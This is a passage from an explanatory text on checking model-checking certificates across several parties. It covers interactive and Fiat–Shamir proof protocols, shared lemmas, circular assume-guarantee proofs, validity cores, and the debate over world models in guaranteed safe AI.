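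In TraceCertRev, the party picks one random number for each variable at the start and uses it throughout. The early questions reveal these numbers, so a prover that remembers them can forge its later answers, as with r = 3 above. The proof that TraceCertRev is safe therefore assumes that the prover forgets each question after answering it.

Czerner and colleagues consider this reasonable if the prover may have bugs but isn't trying to cheat. They suggest that a party could inspect the prover's published code to see that it stores nothing between questions. TraceCertRev can catch mistakes but not fraud by a dishonest operator, because a party on another computer can't tell whether the server runs the published code or whether someone is recording the questions.

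Czerner and colleagues measured the memory saving with TraceCertRev. A party that doesn't trust the prover should insist on TraceCert and expect the prover to need more memory.

### Ten parties, ten conversations

Parties that check the same system don't need to trust each other, because each one picks its own random numbers. If a false claim passes one party's questions with probability at most 2.54 in 10 million, it passes the independent questions of ten parties with probability less than 1 in 10^65. A party that reuses another's random numbers loses this protection, since the prover may already have seen them.

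Interactive checking takes more work than written certificates, because the prover has to answer each party's questions separately. With a written certificate, it can make copies for any number of parties and then go offline. If ten parties have the same requirement, the prover solves the problem once but answers ten sets of questions. If they have ten different requirements, it may also have to solve ten problems.

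Each new conversation gives a dishonest prover another small chance of getting a false claim accepted, whereas a sound checker never accepts a false certificate. A party should therefore limit retries and treat a failed conversation as serious evidence of a bug or fraud. It can also run the protocol twice and require both runs to succeed, which reduces the chance of error from 2.54 in 10 million to about 6 in 100 trillion.

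### Passing the result on

An insurer that has checked a bound witness can forward it to a regulator, who can check it again, but a record of the insurer's conversation with a prover can't convince the regulator in the same way. In the two-graphs game, the party knows which graph it picked in each round, so it could write a perfect record without talking to a prover. The record would look the same even if the two graphs were identical. An iSMC record can be faked too. Anyone who chooses r = 3 first can write down the false polynomial (x² + 3x)/2 as the answer and then add 3 as the "random" question, and the regulator can't tell from the record which came first.

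The regulator could question the prover separately or join the insurer's conversation with it. If the regulator joins, the regulator and the insurer could each commit to a random number before either reveals its number, and use the sum as the question. The sum is random as long as at least one of them chose its number at random and kept it secret until the reveal.

Another option is to make the protocol non-interactive with the *Fiat–Shamir* method. The prover calculates each question itself by hashing the conversation so far, just as the folding step in zero-knowledge model checking obtains its random weights. The prover therefore can't know a question before it has fixed the earlier answers. Anyone can then recalculate the hashes and check the record, so the insurer can forward it as a certificate.

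The method doesn't suit the two-graphs game, where the party has to hide its choice from the prover. It suits TraceCert better, because TraceCert's questions are random numbers that the party reveals anyway. iSMC itself works only as a live exchange with the prover.

The hash must cover the system, the requirement and the trace as well as the answers. If it left out the requirement, a prover could change the requirement afterwards without changing any of the questions.

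Hashing also lets a dishonest prover make repeated attempts without the verifier seeing them. It could add a harmless operation to the trace, recalculate the questions, and repeat this until it gets questions that its false claim would pass. If a false claim passes with a probability of 2.54 in 10 million, this takes about 4 million attempts on average, which may be feasible. A non-interactive version would therefore need a much larger prime, with about 140 bits instead of 61 to reduce the error to 2^−100 for the same trace.

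Even then, the party has to trust that the hash function behaves like a random one. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) demonstrates an attack on a standard protocol that also checks a calculation by turning it into polynomials. For any hash function, the attacker can construct a calculation for which a false result passes the check. The Schneier on Security post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to break real systems, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived.

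The attack relies on a specially designed calculation, and in iSMC the prover supplies the trace. The party therefore has another reason to confirm that every operation in the trace belongs to the model-checking algorithm, since this check leaves a dishonest prover less freedom to design the calculation.

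## When several certificates rest on the same lemma or the same model

Parties that check their own certificates, or question a prover with their own random numbers, are protected from each other's mistakes. But one party's proof can still depend on a fact that another party cares about, and all the proofs are about the same model.

### One party's requirement inside another's certificate

Suppose a system has two bits, a and b, that both start at 0 and swap values at every step. Party 1 requires that a stay 0, and party 2 requires that b stay 0. Both requirements hold, because swapping two zeros changes nothing.

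Neither requirement is an inductive invariant. For example, a is 0 in the state (a, b) = (0, 1), but the next step makes a equal to 1. Party 1's certificate therefore needs a smaller set, which must contain the start state (0, 0) and no state with a = 1. It can't contain (0, 1) either, because that state leads to (1, 0). Only {(0, 0)} is left, so every certificate for party 1 also proves party 2's requirement that b is 0, whether or not party 1 knows about party 2.

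Here both parties receive the same certificate, and each can check it without trusting the other. But party 1's requirement depends on the bit b, which party 1 never mentioned. If a redesign let b start at 1, that requirement would fail one step later.

A *lemma* is a fact that a proof establishes on the way to its conclusion, and a *shared lemma* is one that the certificates of two or more parties depend on. The hospital cart example also has a shared lemma, which is that the cart never enters the restricted room R. The security office's invariant {D, C, W, X} proves this, and if the insurer relies on it, the insurer's list of crash probabilities doesn't need an entry for R.

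Leaving R out without this fact is dangerous. Suppose the cart goes through R on one departure in ten, and the insurer's checker treats a missing value as 0. The line for the dock becomes 0.9·0.025 + 0.1·0 = 0.0225. This is below 0.025, so the checker accepts the list, even though the true crash probability is about 0.077.

The insurer could instead treat every missing value as 1, the highest possible probability. The line for the dock then gives 0.1225 and the check fails, so the insurer needs nothing from the security office. This works because a checker that goes through a list examines every step anyway. But if the set of states is a formula over thousands of latches, a solver can spend most of the checking time confirming that the system never leaves the set, so it makes sense to share that work.

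A shared lemma that holds only with some probability weakens every certificate that uses it. If the cart stayed out of R with probability 0.99 and the insurer's list left out R, the insurer would have to add 0.01 to its limit, raising it from 0.025 to 0.035.

### Who checks the shared lemma

Suppose 20 parties have certificates that rest on the same lemma. Checking the lemma takes 50 seconds, and checking the rest of each certificate takes 2 seconds. If the prover copies the lemma and its proof into every certificate, the parties spend 20·(50 + 2) = 1,040 seconds in total. If someone they all trust checks the lemma once, the total is 50 + 20·2 = 90 seconds.

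The trusted person is a central verifier again, although only for one fact. If the parties work in parallel, the arrangement saves only total computing time, because each of them waits 52 seconds either way.

The prover can also publish the lemma once and have each certificate refer to it by its cryptographic fingerprint, or *hash*. Each party checks the lemma itself and records the hash of the version it accepted. With one certificate per party, checking still takes 1,040 seconds in total, but a party with five requirements would need 60 seconds instead of 260. Nelson and colleagues suggested something similar for their general proof in the Linux kernel. The hash has to cover the proof, the lemma's exact statement, the model and the policy. Otherwise a party might rely on a correct proof about an outdated policy.

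As a compromise, each party can decide at random whether to check the lemma. If each checks it independently with probability 1/4, five of the 20 do so on average, and the total is about 290 seconds. The chance that nobody checks it is (3/4)^20, or about 0.3%. With probability 1/2, the total rises to 540 seconds and the chance that nobody checks falls to about one in a million.

| Method | Total checking time | What a false lemma has to get past |
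|---|---|---|
| Copy in every certificate | 1,040 s | Each party's own checker |
| One trusted check | 90 s | One checker |
| Published once, every party checks | 1,040 s, less if parties have several certificates | Each party's own checker |
| Each party checks with probability 1/4 | 290 s on average | About five checkers, or none with probability 0.3% |

With random checks, a party that finds an error has to warn the others. They can quickly confirm the error themselves, because a false invariant always has a specific fault: a start state outside the set, a forbidden state inside it, or a step that leaves it. But the parties do have to trust each other to carry out the checks. If ten of the 20 never check anything, the chance that a false lemma goes unnoticed rises to 5.6%. Each party also has a reason to skip its 50 seconds of checking and leave the work to the other 19.

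### Copies inside copies

Copying takes far more work when lemmas rest on other lemmas. Suppose the cart's battery loses at most 1 unit of charge per step, and a party wants a limit on the loss over about a million steps. Lemma 0 gives the limit for one step. Lemma 1 covers two steps by using lemma 0 twice, lemma 2 covers four steps by using lemma 1 twice, and so on up to lemma 20, which covers 2^20 steps.

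In a chain of lemmas numbered 0 to 20, each lemma after the first uses the previous one twice. A certificate that stores each lemma once contains 21 short proofs. A certificate that copies a lemma's proof wherever the lemma is used contains two copies of the proof of lemma 19, four of lemma 18 and 1,048,576 of lemma 0. SAT proofs avoid this copying because every later step can use a clause that is already on the list.

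Witness circuits for hardware are harder to combine, because the checker expects one circuit. In a bachelor's thesis, *Certifying constraints from hardware designs*, Beekman (2026) tried this on designs with several requirements. Once the model checker rIC3 has proved one requirement, the tool adds it to the circuit as a constraint, so the search for the next proof can ignore states that violate it. The resulting witness is valid only for the constrained circuit, so the tool merges it with the witness for the constraint. The merged circuit has the latches of both witnesses, and its property is that both of their properties hold. The thesis proves that the merged circuit is a valid witness for the original circuit.

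The times below cover finding and checking the proofs for all of a design's requirements, in seconds:

| Design | Requirements | Separately | With one earlier requirement as a constraint | With several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picorv32 | 7 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| zipcpu | 8 | 44.7 | 28.6 | over 1,000 |
| zippfcache | 7 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| sm98 | 2 | 42.9 | 41.8 | 41.9 |
| mentor | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 57.6 |

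Only zipcpu gained much from sharing one requirement, and sharing several made most designs much slower. Beekman attributes this to the size of the witnesses, since the tool merged witnesses that were already merged. If each new witness contains all the earlier merged ones in full, its size doubles every time, and eight requirements need 255 pieces in total. Merging only the original witnesses would need 36. In a further test, witnesses built this second way were faster to check, but the tool first had to solve every requirement separately, which removes the saving in the search.

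A good lemma can also make a certificate much smaller. Yu, Froleyks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Compositional Hardware Model Checking Certification*, certify a technique for finding signals that settle to a constant soon after a circuit starts. The model checker replaces these signals with constants and proves the requirement for the simplified circuit. The prover then combines two invariants, one showing that the signals settle and one for the simplified circuit, into a single witness circuit, which the checker handles like any other.

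One example is a 14-bit circuit that starts with every bit but one at 1 and shifts in zeros until all the bits are 0. The requirement is that at least one bit is always 0. Without the lemma that the bits settle, the proof method, k-induction, had to rule out a very long sequence of states that the circuit never reaches. The witness had 36 million gates and took 37 minutes to check. With the lemma, it had 2,279 gates and took 0.1 seconds.

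Results on competition benchmarks were more modest. The method solved 29 more safe circuits than k-induction alone, and the checker confirmed all 235 certificates, but checking took on average 11.5 times as long as proving. With a different, BDD-based model checker, five certificates were too large to check within two hours. The largest had 13.5 million gates, for a circuit of about 2,000 gates.

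Yu and colleagues chose a single witness over a multi-stage proof because one simple format is easier to check, and because a format that follows the prover's reasoning has to change for every new technique. But the circuit determines which signals settle, whatever the requirement, so if 20 parties have requirements for one circuit, the same lemma may be repeated in all 20 witnesses.

### Proofs that assume each other

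The two parties with the swapping bits can also split the work. Party 1's proof shows that if b is 0 at one step, a is 0 at the next. Party 2's proof shows the same with a and b exchanged. The reasoning is sound, not circular, because each proof assumes the other party's requirement only at the previous step. If a requirement ever failed, both would have held at the step before the first failure, so the proofs rule that failure out.

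The argument fails if each proof assumes the other's conclusion at the same moment. Suppose the two bits a and b never change and start either both at 0 or both at 1. Then a is 0 whenever b is 0, and b is 0 whenever a is 0. Both proofs are correct, but both bits may be 1 forever.

*Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules* gives an even simpler counterexample, in which the system allows everything and both parties have the same requirement. At the hospital, the security office and the fire service might both require that the cart never enter R. Each could receive a valid proof that its requirement holds if the other's does, and neither proof would depend on how the cart moves. If each proof may assume the requirement only for earlier steps, it has to use the cart's actual steps to show that none of them leads into R.

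The wording of a single requirement can leave a similar gap. Engineers often write "if the surroundings behave as assumed, the system keeps its guarantee". Abadi and Lamport point out in *Conjoining Specifications* that this lets a system break its guarantee first, as long as its surroundings break the assumption later. A cart could crash at step 3 and still satisfy the requirement because someone blocked the corridor at step 5. They instead require the guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than the assumption.

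Requirements that something eventually happens need more care. Suppose two carts meet in a narrow corridor, and each is guaranteed to move if the other eventually does. Both proofs are correct, but the carts can still wait forever. The argument from the first failure doesn't apply, because a requirement of this kind doesn't fail at any particular step. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes an older solution by Amir Pnueli, in which each proof may use only facts from an earlier stage of the reasoning. One cart would have to be able to move without relying on the other, and the second cart's proof could then use that fact.

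Another solution is to include time in the assumptions. Timepiece, the tool from *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022), does this for computer networks. Each invariant describes one component and explicitly includes time, whose order keeps mutual assumptions sound. This could make the formulas harder to solve, but in practice they stay fairly compact.

### Proving each requirement while assuming the rest

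*Efficient Verification of Multi-Property Designs* (Goldberg, Güdemann and colleagues, 2017) applies mutual assumption to circuits with up to thousands of requirements. The method proves each requirement while assuming all the others, without first checking whether those are true. It encodes the assumption by changing the model so that once any requirement fails, the model stays in that state forever. A proof of one requirement therefore covers only runs on which no other requirement has failed before.

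If every requirement passes, all of them hold without any assumptions, and the intersection of their invariants is an inductive invariant of the real model. Every requirement holds at a state in the intersection, so the real model and the changed model have the same next steps from there, and each step leads to a state that is also in the intersection. For the swapping bits, the intersection is {(0, 0)}.

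If a method checks one requirement by assuming another that is false, the first may pass even though it is false too. In an example by Goldberg and colleagues, an 8-bit counter should reset to 0 when it reaches 128 or when a request signal is on, but a bug makes it reset only when both are true. One requirement, that the signal is always on, is false because the signal is an input and can be off. The other, that the counter never exceeds 128, is false because of the bug. But the second requirement passes if the method assumes the first, because the counter does reset at 128 when the signal is always on.

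This is useful for debugging because it identifies the failure that comes first. The method with assumptions took 0.02 seconds at both 18 and 20 bits. Without assumptions, an established tool took 1,278 seconds to find the fault in the second requirement at 18 bits, and at 20 bits it failed within an hour.

One competition design had 33 requirements. With assumptions, 31 passed and two failed, all within 22 seconds. A ten-hour search without assumptions found ten failures, so at least eight of the 31 that passed were false. If each requirement had belonged to a different party, at least eight parties would have held a valid proof for a requirement that fails.

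A party with a circular proof knows only that its requirement won't be the first to fail. To know that it never fails, the party has to check all the other proofs too, or trust the parties that did. Each party also has to show its requirement to the rest. The prover can remove this dependence by combining the invariants and giving every party the combined one, but this makes the certificate longer. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* (2000) proves for its own rules that such translations between circular and non-circular proofs are efficient in both directions.

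When all the requirements hold, the assumptions save little time, but reusing lemmas helps. To prove a requirement, the model checker IC3 collects clauses that are true in every reachable state, so the proof of the next requirement can start from them. On a design with 630 requirements, all true, Goldberg and colleagues finished in 1.9 hours with reuse. Without it, 505 requirements were still unsolved after ten hours.

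Proving all requirements together is sometimes better than proving them separately and sometimes much worse. In one test with the first 100 requirements of a design, a joint proof attempt solved none in ten hours, while separate proofs solved 97 in 53 minutes. Goldberg and colleagues explain that each requirement may depend on only a few latches, but the full set depends on many. On another design, the joint proof was faster.

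### Finding out what a proof used

To tell whom a change affects, each party has to know which facts its proof uses. Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen (2016), in *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties*, identify these facts automatically. When a modern solver finds that no assignment satisfies a list of conditions, it can also return a shorter list of those conditions that is already contradictory. Their method applies this to an inductive proof to extract the parts of the model that the proof needs, which they call an *inductive validity core*.

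For example, the three-bit counter from the hardware section adds 2 or waits, and must never show 5. The proof uses only the fact that the lowest bit starts at 0 and never changes. An engineer could redesign the upper two bits without invalidating the proof.

A core can also expose mistakes in the model. Suppose one assumption is that the corridor door is always locked and another is that it opens at noon. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a solver can prove that the cart never crashes. The core would contain the two assumptions about the door and nothing about the cart, so a reader would see that something was wrong. Ghassabani and colleagues list such overly strict assumptions among the problems that cores can help diagnose.

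Facts outside a proof's core may still matter, because the requirement may have other proofs that use them. If a locked door and a route plan each keep the cart out of R, one proof may need only the door and another only the plan. Comparing several parties' cores can show whether their proofs all depend on the same fact. If all 20 proofs use the door and none uses the plan, one broken lock would invalidate all of them, so the prover could give some parties a proof based on the plan instead.

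### After a change

The hospital cart shows how differently one change can affect the parties. The table assumes that the lists of the logistics desk and the insurer include entries for R. Their old certificates then fare as follows:

| Change | Security office | Logistics desk | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the corridor rise from 2% to 3% | valid | valid | rejected |
| Returns to the dock rise from 8% to 20% | valid | valid | valid, with no slack left |
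| The corridor leads to R once in 1,000 times | rejected | valid | valid |
| The policy goes through R on one departure in ten | rejected | rejected | rejected |

The security office's certificate depends only on which steps are possible, so no change in the probabilities of existing steps can affect it. In the third row, the insurer's line for the corridor gives about 0.0225, which is still below 0.025. But if the insurer had left out R and relied on the security office's invariant as a shared lemma, its certificate would have failed along with the invariant, even though the insurer's requirement still holds.

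If a shared lemma is false, every certificate that uses it no longer proves its requirement, but the parties may not have to start again. Suppose the lemma says that the system stays in a set S, and the prover finds a smaller set S′ that the system never leaves. Each party's private part was valid for every state in S, so it is valid for every state in S′. The parties need to check only the new lemma and that S′ lies inside S. If the replacement set instead contains states outside S, each party also has to check its private part for those states.

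In principle, every party has to recheck when the policy changes. If the certificate lists states explicitly, each party can recheck only the states where the policy's action has changed. A lemma could also cite a hash of only the parts of the model that appear in its core, so that changes to other parts leave it valid. The parties then have to place some trust in the program that computes the core, unless the checker confirms the proof using only those parts. The operator should keep the old policy running until every party has accepted its new certificate. A party that assumed another's requirement also has to recheck when the other party changes or withdraws it.

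Engineers often make mistakes when they combine proofs by hand. *Next-Generation Formal Property Verification*, by Seligman, Baddam and colleagues, reports many real cases in which every separate proof ran correctly but someone made a mistake combining them or reusing a script from an earlier project. For instance, a script that lists the requirements to prove may still report success after an update without trying to prove a newly added requirement. A script that proves a requirement separately for each processor instruction may miss an instruction added later.

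In another of their examples, an engineer proves a lemma only for the first 50 steps, because a complete proof is too hard, and then uses it to prove the main requirement. The tool reports the requirement as fully proven, although the proof covers only those 50 steps. If 20 parties relied on that lemma, all 20 results would have the same limit, and each party might see only its own proof, reported as complete.

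Seligman and colleagues at Cadence and Qualcomm built a tool that records the dependencies between proofs as a tree. It marks a requirement as proven only if all the lemmas below it are proven. Otherwise, it finds the lowest number of steps for which any of them has been checked and passes that number up the tree. It also supports requirements that assume each other, with proofs that all of them hold at the start and that each holds at the next step if all have held so far. Separate parties need the same record to tell who has to recheck after a change.

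### The model that every party shares

Different parties can run different checkers on different computers, but the checkers usually all use the same model of the system, and none of them can detect an error in that model. A shared commitment, as in zero-knowledge model checking, can show that all the proofs are about one system, but not that the model describes that system well.

Parties can reduce this risk by building their own models. A lemma that limits which states the system can reach carries over from one model to another if every step possible in the second is also possible in the first. The prover should therefore prove shared lemmas in a model that allows every step the parties' models allow.

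Critics of guaranteed safe AI, the approach that Dalrymple and colleagues set out, regard the model as its weakest point. They argue that a proof holds only for a simplified and uncertain description of the world, and that good results in software are weak evidence about physical systems. Their example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, where engineers could prove that the onboard software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that no transistor would fail. They also ask how anyone can know that a given machine is the one described in the proof.

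Defenders reply that a model doesn't need to be exact, as long as it allows everything that can really happen. They call such a model a *sound overapproximation*. The insurer's certificate gives a numerical example. For the corridor, it requires the crash probability plus 0.08·0.025 to be at most 0.025. The insurer therefore doesn't need to know the exact crash probability, only that it is at most 0.023.

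The disagreement is then about whether anyone can establish such limits. For the corridor it is possible but takes many trips. If the hospital saw 160 crashes in 8,000 trips through the corridor, it could be about 95% confident that the crash rate was below 0.023, provided conditions stayed the same. Defenders agree that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, and recommend it for fields with a solid scientific basis, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Critics doubt that useful limits are feasible even for systems much simpler than human behaviour, and want to see a working demonstration first.

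A very cautious model can also rule out too much. Defenders suggest that one could guarantee that a virus doesn't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, without simulating the whole body. They acknowledge that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Another of their examples is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation, which represents the soft rubber of the bat with a few extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to learn to beat most people, but it is a poor model for a certificate because nobody has proved a limit on how far it can be from reality.

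Defenders would also monitor the running system, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. One critic welcomes monitoring but objects that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection is fair if the proof is presented as a guarantee about the world, but not if it is presented as a guarantee about the model. To check that the machine is the right one, defenders point to cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, but the parties then have to trust that hardware.

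Wording the requirements is a harder problem. Critics give the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to other computers, and one request triggers an unknown bug in a database server. To require that the program do no harm, a party would have to describe every system it might affect. Defenders would avoid defining harm in general by listing the states that the system must not enter in one particular setting, or by requiring only that a backup controller can always bring it back to safety.

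That makes it possible to write requirements, but it leaves out whatever nobody thought to list. Having more parties helps if they look at the system differently. An insurer is more likely than a logistics desk to question the crash probability in the corridor. But parties often take their definitions from the model as well. The scraped bed from the first section, for example, is missing from all three parties' requirements, and comparing their certificates wouldn't reveal the omission. Someone has to compare the definitions with what happens in the corridor.
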